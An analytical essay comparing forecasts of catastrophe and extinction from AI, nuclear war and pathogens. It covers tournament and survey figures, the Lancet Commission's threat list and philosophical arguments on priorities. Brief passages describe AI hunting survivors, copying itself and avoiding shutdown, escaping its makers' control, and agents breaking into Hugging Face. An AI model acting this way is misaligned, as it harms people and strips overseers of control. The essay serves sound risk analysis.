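Both groups treated nuclear war as a nearly constant danger, which makes sense for weapons that already exist. They expected the danger from AI to jump after 2030, about thirtyfold for the superforecasters and fivefold for the AI experts, so in 2022 both groups saw AI mainly as a long-run danger. In the superforecasters' forecasts, the annual danger from AI always stays below that from nuclear war. From the 2030s on, the AI experts put the annual danger from AI at about twice the nuclear experts' figure for nuclear war, so the experts' forecasts make AI the more likely cause of a catastrophe by 2050.

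### AI leads for extinction

The superforecasters thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause human extinction by 2100. They considered nuclear catastrophes more likely than AI catastrophes, but much easier to survive. Their medians imply that about one in 54 nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with one in six AI catastrophes. The specialists' figures imply one in 15 for nuclear catastrophes and one in four for AI.

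In their written arguments, forecasters expected people in remote places to survive a nuclear war. Some expected them to survive an attack by AI too, because it would have little reason to make the great effort of hunting down millions of scattered people. Others replied that an AI system could kill them without hunting them down, by using up resources they need to live or by cooling the planet to suit its machines.

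Experts' and superforecasters' estimates differed twofold on the chance of a nuclear catastrophe but sevenfold on the chance of human extinction from nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests they disagreed more about nuclear winter than about whether a war would happen. Teams also disagreed about how to estimate the risk from so few past events. Some counted no nuclear catastrophes since 1945, others counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two hostile uses, and one team noted that such choices could change an estimate tenfold or more.

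The strangest disagreement is over engineered pathogens. Superforecasters put the risk of extinction from them at about a seventh of the nuclear risk, whereas Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at 33 times the nuclear risk. His category is broader because it includes permanent collapse, but that can hardly explain so large a difference. The biology experts' estimate of 1% is closer to Ord's. Yet Williams reports that experts and superforecasters gave fairly similar answers about laboratory escapes and biological attacks, the main ways such a disaster could begin. Perhaps the experts had other routes in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen, or perhaps one group's answers were inconsistent.

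Much of the disagreement over AI remains when forecasters assume that AGI arrives, and concerns what AGI would do. After the tournament, the organizers asked participants to suppose that AGI existed by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median for AI extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The gap between the two groups shrank from about ninefold to sixfold.

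### If AI progress is slow or rapid

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports newer estimates, from the ninth survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The survey used the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe, but asked for separate answers for a slow and a rapid scenario. AI in 2030 is no more than a capable assistant to human workers in the slow scenario, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

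| AI progress by 2030 | AI catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | AI's share of all catastrophic risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | About 30% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% | About 67% |

These are the median expert's answers. For 2050 and 2100, the slow row is close to what superforecasters said in 2022, and the rapid row is close to what AI experts said. Answers to the AGI question show that the speed of AI was only part of what the two groups disagreed about.

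Each row assumes a particular pace of AI progress, so neither is an overall forecast. Someone who gave rapid progress a one-in-four chance, and treated everything else as slow, would get an overall risk of about 4% by 2100. The table also doesn't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk fivefold, because a world with slow progress might differ in other ways, such as by being poorer or more tightly regulated.

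The 67% also depends on how forecasters assigned deaths to causes. Some gave AI a large share because they thought it would play a part in almost any future catastrophe, including wars and epidemics, while others counted those dangers separately.

Superforecasters and experts disagree about the chance of AI accidents that kill hundreds of millions, but superforecasters are at least as worried as experts about smaller ones. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance, and the median expert 62%, that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050.

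All these questions measure deaths or money, so they don't cover permanent disempowerment. The panel did give about a 25% chance that two of the eight biggest democratic economies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. That would be a grave loss of political freedom, but it might not be permanent, since people have overthrown authoritarian governments many times. The survey closed a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the answers don't reflect that incident.

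### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts ran the best-known surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 (*FAQ*). In the 2023 round, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In the latest round, answered in December 2024 but not published until September 2026, the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

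The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few people change their answers. Across all versions of the question in the latest survey, 51% of researchers gave 10% or more. If a few in a hundred had answered below 10% instead, the median would have been below 10% too.

The question sets no deadline and includes disempowerment, so its 10% doesn't contradict the tournament's 3% for extinction by 2100. Its wording also affects the estimates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the full report on the 2023 round, gives a median of 10% among researchers asked about the same outcome resulting from human inability to control AI. That is twice the median for the general question, although loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause the outcome. Each researcher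 saw only one version, so the inconsistency is between the groups' answers, not within any individual's. Wording also shifts answers about timing. In the latest survey, researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2042 but to be able to take over every occupation only by 2098.

Only about 10% of the researchers invited to the latest round replied. If those who would answer 10% or more were three times as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would be about 26%, not the 51% observed. The median would fall, but a quarter of the field would still hold a view that most people would find alarming. A bias that large seems unlikely, since most groups of researchers replied at similar rates in 2023. The survey probably also underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its names.

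A newer poll of 103 AI researchers is too small to add much. Cybernews conducted it in early October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. The two answers are compatible, because a respondent might consider a 5% chance a "major risk".

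### A 10% chance of what?

IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to be more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. This does not necessarily show much greater alarm than the tournament did, because the study sets a far lower bar for catastrophe, with examples such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A million deaths is 1/800 of the number that defines a global catastrophe in this report, and a single bad hurricane can do $100 billion of damage.

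The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts rate each risk anonymously, see how the others reasoned and revise their answers. The experts did this three times in late 2025. The 18 risks apply to a future in which governments and companies carry on as usual. With practical safeguards in place, the experts put only five above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power.

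Even with the lower threshold, the figures look high. The LEAP experts gave a 62% chance of an AI event causing 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance of any such event by 2031. That is hard to reconcile with 18 separate risks each having a more than 10% chance of doing similar or worse harm by 2030.

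Some of the gap may come from slow harms, such as unemployment, that never occur as a single event. The answer format may explain more of it, because experts in the Delphi study spread their probabilities over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Someone who had no idea and divided them equally would put 20% on catastrophic. The study's ranking of AI risks is therefore more useful than its percentages.

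### How the forecasts have held up

By 2025 the tournament's organizers could check 38 of its 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants had badly underestimated AI, the superforecasters most of all. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
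|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Participants overestimated progress in some technologies. They expected machines to capture 30 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually did, and they expected clean hydrogen to be much cheaper than it was. Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Both were far more accurate than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat a simple extrapolation of the existing trend.

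The superforecasters' mistakes about the speed of AI progress are a good reason to discount their confidence that dangerous AI was far off, but a weaker reason to accept the experts' estimates of extinction. Superforecasters who assumed that AGI would exist by 2070 still gave only a 1% chance of extinction by 2100, so fully correcting the mistake about speed could still leave an estimate far below the experts'.

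Trusting the participants who have been most accurate in the short run would not settle the matter. The organizers found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy so far and their views on any of the long-run risks. The most accurate quarter were not clearly more or less worried than the rest.

### Who answered, and how they answered

The organizers recruited some of the experts through organizations that work on existential risk. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement that takes extinction risk unusually seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been the ones who found the subject most compelling.

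This kind of selection can have a large effect. In one extreme case, the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered almost the same question as the AI researchers, and their median was about 50%, compared with 5% for the researchers. Selection can also work the other way. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were the least concerned. Perhaps they would worry more if they knew the arguments, or perhaps people who aren't worried don't read them.

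Reciprocal scoring, which rates forecasters on how well they predict other people's answers, seems to favour the sceptics. The median forecast for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top-scoring fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top-scoring fifth of experts, though the latter group had only five members. According to Hadshar, superforecasters also scored better because they were good at predicting one another. They are a small community who have compared forecasts for years, so their higher scores don't necessarily show that they are better at predicting the future.

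The format of an answer can matter even more than who gives it. In a separate survey of the public, the organizers asked some people for the chance of extinction as a percentage and others for odds written as "1 in X". The median was 5% with percentages and about 1 in 15 million with odds. People asked for a percentage tend to think of numbers between 1 and 99, while people asked for odds think of lotteries and lightning. The examples given with the question may have added to the effect.

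A member of the Forecasting Research Institute's staff, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among experts, because most already had views, and among superforecasters, because they are used to small probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would change an estimate more than fivefold. The tournament's background material on AI extinction also quoted seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%, and these may have influenced the experts' median of 3%.

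Months of discussion changed few minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, point out that this is less puzzling if people look for support for what they already think, and do so more freely when no result can prove them wrong for decades, than if they calmly weigh evidence. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. People who gave high risk estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons, so part of each answer may reflect a person's general outlook. Comparing one person's answers across dangers partly removes this effect, so people's rankings of the dangers are somewhat more trustworthy than their percentages.

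### Should governments use these numbers?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base policy on forecasts of extinction by AI. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire because many houses have burned, and astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact because they understand gravity. Forecasters of extinction by AI have no past cases or comparable theory to work from, so they can rely only on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments need better grounds to restrict what people may do, because reasonable people can reject such judgements.

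They also argue that nobody can tell who is good at forecasting very rare events. Forecasters often score themselves by the square of the error. If an event has a true chance of 0.1% and doesn't happen, someone who said 0.1% loses almost nothing, and someone who said 5% loses 0.0025. Someone who answers 50% to a yes-or-no question loses 0.25, a hundred times as much. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate every small risk fiftyfold and still have an excellent record.

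In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that nobody knows how to estimate the probability, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

The main reply is that governments can't avoid making a judgement. One that does nothing about a danger is acting as if the danger were small or impossible to reduce, and it has no better evidence for that than Hinton has for 10%. The objection also applies to nuclear winter and to an engineered pandemic that kills billions. Nobody has seen either, but few people would want governments to ignore them until they had reliable frequencies. Karger and colleagues accept that even skilled forecasters have limited ability to predict unprecedented events, but still think their methods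 can help in such debates. Giving probabilities as numbers at least makes disagreements visible, since two people who both call extinction from AI "unlikely" may mean 10% and 0.01%.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a government shouldn't adopt a costly policy that makes sense if the risk is 3% but not if it is 0.38%, because the evidence can't show which estimate is closer to the truth. The estimates are still useful for choosing policies that would be sensible at either figure, such as requiring AI companies to report serious incidents.

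### What the 2030 answers can settle

The next large group of tournament questions will have answers at the end of 2030, but most of those answers will be weak evidence about whose extinction forecasts are right. Superforecasters gave a 99.99% chance, and AI experts 99.65%, that no AI catastrophe would happen by then, so another four years without one would fit both forecasts almost equally well. Both groups also expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each, and put the chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people at 4% to 4.5%.

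The questions about AI progress separate the superforecasters and the experts better. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If Bostrom does affirm it, someone who began undecided between the two groups should favour the experts by nine to one. If he doesn't, the odds move only to about 52 to 48 in favour of the superforecasters. Either result would be evidence about the speed of AI progress, and only indirectly about extinction.

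The organizers will also be able to check whether people who were accurate over eight years hold different views on the long-run risks. This could be more informative than the results from the first three years, but it may not be, because the most and least worried participants agreed on many of the shorter-range questions. If both sides expect the same events by 2030, nobody can use those events to tell which side is right about 2100.

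A follow-up project in 2023 brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether METR or a similar organization would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points between them by only about one point. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm, such as a major fall in population or extinction, and the worried group gave 40%.

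## From the size of a risk to its priority

People who accept the same forecasts can still disagree about which danger should come first. A ranking also depends on how much worse extinction is than a disaster with survivors, and on what people can do to prevent either.

### Equal deaths, unequal losses

Suppose a world of 8 billion people faces two dangers this century. One has a 4% chance of killing 10% of humanity, and the other has a 0.4% chance of killing everyone. These are close to the superforecasters' figures for a nuclear catastrophe and for extinction caused by AI. The expected deaths are equal:

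- 10% disaster: 0.04 × 800 million = 32 million
- extinction: 0.004 × 8 billion = 32 million

Each person's chance of dying is also the same, at 0.4%. Someone who cares only about people alive today might even put the 10% disaster first, because billions of survivors would suffer hunger, injury and grief.

The tie disappears if future generations count. Suppose 100 million children would be born every year, somewhat fewer than now, and the population would recover quickly from the 10% disaster. The table adds the people who would never be born to the people who would die.

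| How future people count | Expected loss from the 10% disaster | Expected loss from extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 32 million | 32 million |
| Fully, if humanity would last another 1,000 years | About 32 million | 432 million |
| Fully, if it would last another million years | About 32 million | About 400 billion |
| Without end, but 1% less for each year of delay | About 32 million | 72 million |

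The last row uses a discount rate, as economists do when comparing costs and benefits at different dates. Even a rate of 1% a year shrinks an endless future to the equivalent of 10 billion births. Many philosophers accept discounting for money, which people can invest, but see no reason a life should matter less because it comes later.

### Parfit's last 1%

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He argued that the difference between the second and third is larger than the difference between the first and second. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization is only a few thousand years old, so all of history so far may be a tiny fraction of what could happen. In Toby Ord's retelling, cited by the non-profit Globaia, the 99% war leads to a dark age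 lasting centuries, but if the survivors eventually rebuild, most of the possible future remains.

Parfit thought that people with different values could agree with him. Utilitarians would regret the happiness that extinction would prevent. Others might care more about science, art and progress towards a just world, all of which would end with the last people. This second reason doesn't depend on whether it is good to create more happy people.

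That claim is the main point of dispute. Many people think that someone who is never born loses nothing. On this view the 99% war is nearly as bad as extinction, because it kills 7.9 billion people and the last 1% adds only 80 million. In 2019 Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber put a similar comparison to British and American participants, using a catastrophe that kills 80%. Fewer than a quarter thought the difference between that catastrophe and extinction was larger than the difference between no catastrophe and that one. About three quarters did when the researchers told them that humanity would otherwise have a very long and very good future. Much of the public's disagreement with Parfit may therefore be about what the future will be like.

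His argument also assumes that the survivors recover. Our World in Data's *Nuclear weapons* says it is unclear whether humanity could survive a full-scale nuclear war. If it could not, such a war would count as extinction in this comparison. However, the food and climate models described earlier give good reason to expect survivors in places such as Australia and New Zealand.

### Ord's case and Thorstad's reply

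Ord argues in *The Precipice* that a person's importance doesn't depend on when they live, just as it doesn't depend on where. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, so most of the people extinction would affect have not yet been born. He also gives reasons to prevent extinction that don't depend on the number of future people, such as a duty to past generations to pass on what they built.

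The calculation can lead to extreme conclusions. Nick Bostrom assumed in 2013 that the Earth could support 10^16 future lives. On that assumption, cutting extinction risk by a millionth of one percentage point would save 100 million lives in expectation, more than almost any other project could save. Anyone who accepts this reasoning has to prioritize a barely measurable change in extinction risk over ending malaria.

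David Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) shows that such results depend on an assumption about later centuries. Suppose that the risk of extinction is r in every century, and that each century humanity survives is worth the same. If people get through the present century, the expected number of centuries, including this one, is

1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + … = 1/r

If this century's risk, r, is cut by a fraction f, the chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Multiplying that by the expected future of 1/r centuries gives a gain of f centuries. Cutting the risk by a tenth is therefore worth ten years, and eliminating it for the whole century is worth 100 years. The gain doesn't depend on the level of risk, because a higher risk means there is more to remove now but also a shorter future to save.

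Ord would reply that the risk will not stay constant. He thinks humanity is in an unusually dangerous period that began with the atomic bomb, and will either bring the danger under control or not survive it. The next table shows the value of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% under different assumptions about later centuries.

| Risk in later centuries | Value of the cut |
|---|---|
| 20% for ever | 10 years |
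| 1% from next century | 200 years |
| 0.1% from next century | 2,000 years |
| 20% for nine more centuries, then 0.1% | About 280 years |

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far and so soon. Colonies on other planets would protect people from a nuclear winter but perhaps not from a hostile AI, and nobody has shown that governments will become much wiser. He is right that those who value a vast future should explain how it will become safe. Some of them expect well-designed AI to make it safe, though AI is also the technology they fear most.

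But extinction still outweighs the 10% disaster on Thorstad's argument. Even at a constant risk of 20% a century, surviving this century gives humanity an expected five centuries and about 50 billion births. In the earlier example, extinction would then mean the loss of about 232 million expected lives, seven times as many as the 10% disaster. His point is mainly about how much to spend on preventing extinction when the same money could help people now. Oddly, his argument also makes each percentage point of risk reduction more valuable if sceptics are right that the risk is low. At 1% a century, humanity can expect about 100 centuries, so removing a percentage point is worth 20 times as much as at 20%.

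### A case that ignores future generations

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley try to avoid this dispute in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023). They argue that the ordinary cost-benefit analysis governments apply to road safety justifies doing much more to prevent catastrophes, even if governments count only their own living citizens.

They consider a package of US measures costing up to $400 billion over ten years, including AI safety research and better defences against pandemics. They think it would cut the risk of an existential catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Among about 330 million Americans, that would save 330,000 lives in expectation, at roughly $1.2 million each. The US Department of Transportation was willing to spend almost $12 million to prevent one death.

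The weakest assumption is that the package would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. If it cut the risk by only 0.01 points, each life saved would cost about $12 million and the case would be borderline. The superforecasters' 1% chance of extinction by 2100 is about 0.13% per decade, so a 0.1-point cut would remove three quarters of that risk. Cost-benefit analysis also counts catastrophes with survivors, which makes a 0.1-point cut easier to reach, but it would still be ambitious. The argument is therefore stronger for cheap, well-understood measures than for the full $400 billion package.

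Shulman and Thornley also accept that this method would reject refuges that could prevent extinction by sheltering a few thousand people through a catastrophe, because they would save too few of today's citizens. They suggest that governments might still build some, because many voters would pay a little to protect humanity's future. But they think a democracy should not make the much larger sacrifices that a strict concern for future generations could require, since most citizens don't share that concern.

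### What extra money can do

A danger can be enormous and still be a poor use of the next dollar, if nobody knows how to reduce it or if others already pay for the best work. Effective altruists often divide the value of extra money into three parts:

good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (share solved per 1% more resources) × (percentage increase in resources per extra dollar)

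The middle term is tractability, and the last is neglectedness. Another $10 million increases funding for a $100 million field by 10%, but for a $2.5 billion field by only 0.4%. If the two problems were equally large and tractable, the money would do 25 times as much good in the smaller field. This is only a rule of thumb, since a field can be small because there is little useful work to do or because it lacks the people to spend more.

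Figures for current spending are patchy, and they rarely measure the same thing:

- Nuclear war: the nine nuclear-armed states spent about $100 billion on their weapons in 2024, according to the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons. The US agency that maintains American warheads spends roughly $2.5 billion a year on preventing proliferation. Private donors give perhaps $30–50 million a year for work on nuclear risk.
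- Engineered pathogens: researchers at Johns Hopkins counted about $1.6 billion for biosecurity in the American federal budget for 2019. Ord noted in 2020 that the staff who support the convention banning biological weapons had a budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant.
- Loss of control over AI: rough counts put donations for AI safety at around $100 million a year in the mid-2020s. AI companies also pay for safety research, but they don't publish comparable figures.
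- Misinformation: there is no good total. Meta reported in 2023 that it had spent more than $20 billion on safety and security since 2016, but this includes work against spam, fraud and child abuse.

These figures support the claim that loss of control gets less money than the other dangers, though company spending could change that conclusion. They don't show that enough is spent on preventing nuclear war, because most of the $100 billion pays for the weapons themselves, and whether that spending makes war more or less likely depends on how well deterrence works.

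Tractability is harder to measure, but a nuclear-risk survey by Williams and colleagues, covering 23 policies, allows a rough estimate. By the experts' estimates, spending $500 million to promote a secure communications network would make governments 10 percentage points more likely to set one up, and the network would cut the 5% risk of a war with at least 10 million deaths by 2045 by a quarter. The promotion would therefore lower that risk by 5% × 25% × 10%, or 0.125 percentage points. If such a war killed 10 million people, this would save an expected 12,500 lives for $40,000 each. Using the superforecasters' 1% estimate of the war risk instead, each life would cost $200,000.

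Both prices are far below the $12 million that the US Department of Transportation would pay to save a life, but well above the roughly $5,000 that the best malaria charities need. If such a war typically killed 100 million people, the experts' figures would give about $4,000 per life, which is comparable to those charities. The estimate leaves out the cost of building the network, and the experts were guessing about how much promotion would achieve. It still shows that a small cut in a large risk can be worth the money even without counting future generations.

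### How forecasters would divide the money

Participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament said how they would divide money among the dangers. AI usually came first when the question was about extra money. When it was about dividing $50 billion from scratch, nuclear war came first in the superforecasters' final answers.

These answers are compatible. Extra money adds to the diplomats, inspectors and treaties that countries already pay for, so a participant could think AI has the largest funding gap. Dividing money from scratch means paying for everything again, including nuclear safeguards that nobody would want to lose. The superforecasters also considered a nuclear catastrophe about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe by 2100. Asking only which danger "deserves the most money" is misleading, because the answer can depend on whether existing spending stays in place.

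### The Lancet Commission's 17 threats

The *Lancet* Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, which published its findings in October 2026, compares dangers very differently. It is separate from the *Lancet* commission on misinformation. It measures harm in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each equal to one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death.

A threat had to account for at least 1 billion disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) between 2025 and 2100 to make the list, and there had to be measures able to reduce it, according to Asianet Newsable's *Global Health Review Flags Seventeen Growing Threats That Could Shape Humanity's Future*. Co-chair Natalia Kanem calls this definition "deliberately inclusive" in *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) and says it explains why obesity and low educational attainment are on the same list as nuclear war.

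Seventeen threats qualified. The commission found that two of them, nuclear conflict and malicious use of AI, had "extinction potential" by 2100. Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, lists the other 15:

- diseases and habits: antimicrobial resistance, childhood malnutrition, high alcohol use, high blood pressure, naturally occurring pandemics, obesity, poor mental health, smoking and unhealthy ageing;
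- social and environmental conditions: air pollution, climate change, conventional armed conflict, income inequality, low educational attainment and the collapse of international health aid.

For comparison, COVID-19 caused about 500 million DALYs. The figures below show the loss that policy could avoid, which the commission measured as the gap between a plausible best future and a plausible worst one.

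| Threat | Avoidable loss, 2025–2100 | Equivalent in COVID-19 pandemics |
|---|---|---|
| Obesity, including poor diet and low physical activity | 23.1 billion DALYs | 46 |
| Malicious use of AI | 10.4 billion DALYs | 21 |
| Climate change (1.8°C of warming instead of 4.4°C) | 1.89 billion DALYs | 4 |

Nuclear conflict also passes the 1 billion threshold. CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* describes the losses from malicious AI and obesity as about the same, but the loss from obesity is more than twice as large. The obesity figure is also based on much better data, since no global malicious AI event has happened. Dockrill points out that the figures shouldn't be added up, because one person's lost years can appear under several threats.

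The commission's categories matter as much as its numbers. Its list omits misinformation and has no separate entry for engineered pathogens. It counts biological weapons made with AI under malicious AI, and its pandemic entry covers only natural pandemics. According to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*, the malicious AI category also includes loss of control, although an AI system can escape its makers' control without a malicious user. Someone who puts pathogens first and someone who puts loss of control first could therefore both cite the same 10.4 billion figure.

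Dockrill reports that the commission left out mirror life because nobody has created it and it is too early to put numbers on the danger. It left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because they are so unlikely before 2100. Excluding mirror life for that reason is understandable in a study that compares quantities. Nobody has built an AI system able to escape control permanently either, but one difference is that forecasters had already published probabilities for AI. A danger left out for lack of numbers isn't necessarily small, and mirror life may be among the easiest dangers to prevent.

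### Did the commission weight its figures by probability?

A figure of 10.4 billion DALYs could be the harm from a rare, immense disaster multiplied by its probability, or the harm from a smaller disaster that the commission assumed would happen. The two interpretations would lead to very different priorities.

The World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* calls the measure "cumulative expected amenable" DALYs. The word "expected" suggests that losses are weighted by their probability, as they would be in statistics. But the same description defines the measure as the difference between a plausible best and a plausible worst scenario, which can be calculated without probabilities, so the wording does not prove that the measure is weighted.

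The AI figure is too small to be the full loss from human extinction. If everyone alive today died and lost an average of 40 healthy years, the loss would be 320 billion DALYs, more than the 246 billion that the commission expects from all disease and injury by 2100. The AI figure is about 3% of that 320 billion. It could be the loss from extinction multiplied by a probability of about 3%, which is also the AI experts' median in the tournament that the commission drew on. It could also be the unweighted loss from a disaster that killed 260 million people.

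Weighting is the more likely explanation, but the match with 3% may be a coincidence, since the commission also considered disasters short of extinction. Anderson reports that the commission cited both the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.4%. If the AI figure is based on the 3%, using 0.4% instead would reduce it from 10.4 billion to about 1.4 billion, barely enough to make the list. The figure is therefore much too uncertain for a precise comparison with obesity.

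### What DALYs leave out

DALYs are useful for showing the scale of slow harms that rarely make headlines. They measure deaths and disabilities from a famine, a war or a bad diet in one unit, and give more weight to a death at 20 than to one at 80.

DALYs leave out people who are never born. According to Dockrill, the commission expects better education to reduce the burden of disease partly by slowing population growth, since fewer people means less illness. That makes sense for planning hospitals. But taken literally, the same measure would show the burden falling steadily if everyone stopped having children, and reaching zero at extinction. For Parfit, this leaves out most of what is bad about extinction.

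Permanent disempowerment could also score close to zero in DALYs if people stayed healthy while machines ran everything. DALYs also leave out lost freedom, lost knowledge and most effects after 2100. They count deaths caused by misinformation, for example when people refuse a vaccine, but not damage to elections or trust.

The commission seems aware of the problem, since it presents its threats as a pyramid with the two extinction threats in a separate category, even though obesity accounts for more DALYs than malicious AI. According to CNN, an editorial in *The Lancet* says the aim is to prompt action rather than to rank the threats. Health ministers can reasonably use the DALY figures to divide their budgets, but they should not use them to decide how much a government spends on preventing extinction.

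### Measures that all four views can support

People who disagree about the ranking can still agree on measures that reduce several dangers or cost little, such as better communication between nuclear-armed states. A secure line that lets leaders confirm who is speaking would help them after a false alarm and make it easier to expose a forged recording or an intrusion by an AI agent. Governments could also include any AI used in early warning in their internal reviews of how a missile might be launched by accident.

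Disease surveillance, cleaner indoor air and the capacity to make vaccines quickly would help against natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks. Their benefits against ordinary flu might justify much of their cost. Screening all orders for synthetic DNA, not just those from researchers with federal funding, would make an attack harder whether the attacker's instructions came from an AI system or a textbook.

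Requiring AI companies to report serious incidents and admit independent investigators would help both those worried about fraud and misinformation and those worried about loss of control, because both groups need records that the companies now hold. The rules would have to cover both kinds of harm, because if they covered only mass deaths, companies would not have to report a chatbot that quietly misled millions of voters.

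Food security is easy to overlook. World grain stocks would last roughly four months at normal consumption, or longer if people ate the grain that now goes to animals. Larger reserves and plans for growing food in cold or dim conditions would save lives after a nuclear war, a large volcanic eruption or an attack on crops. They would also make survivors less likely to fight over the remaining food.

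The commission's recommendations overlap with these. Dockrill lists health systems ready for such threats, a permanent body to monitor them, and far more investment in innovation in areas such as health, climate and technology. That investment should come with conditions, because faster progress in AI and biology could add to the dangers as well as strengthen the defences.

Taking missiles off high alert would be harder to agree on. *When Communication Enables Catastrophe* (2026) estimates that a civilization with weapons on high alert faces an annual risk of nuclear catastrophe of roughly 0.1–1%, and recommends lowering the alert level. People who put pathogens or AI first can support this without giving up anything. Military planners oppose it because they worry that an enemy could destroy missiles that are not ready to launch. The United States has much less reason to worry about this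 because an attacker can't easily find its submarines at sea.
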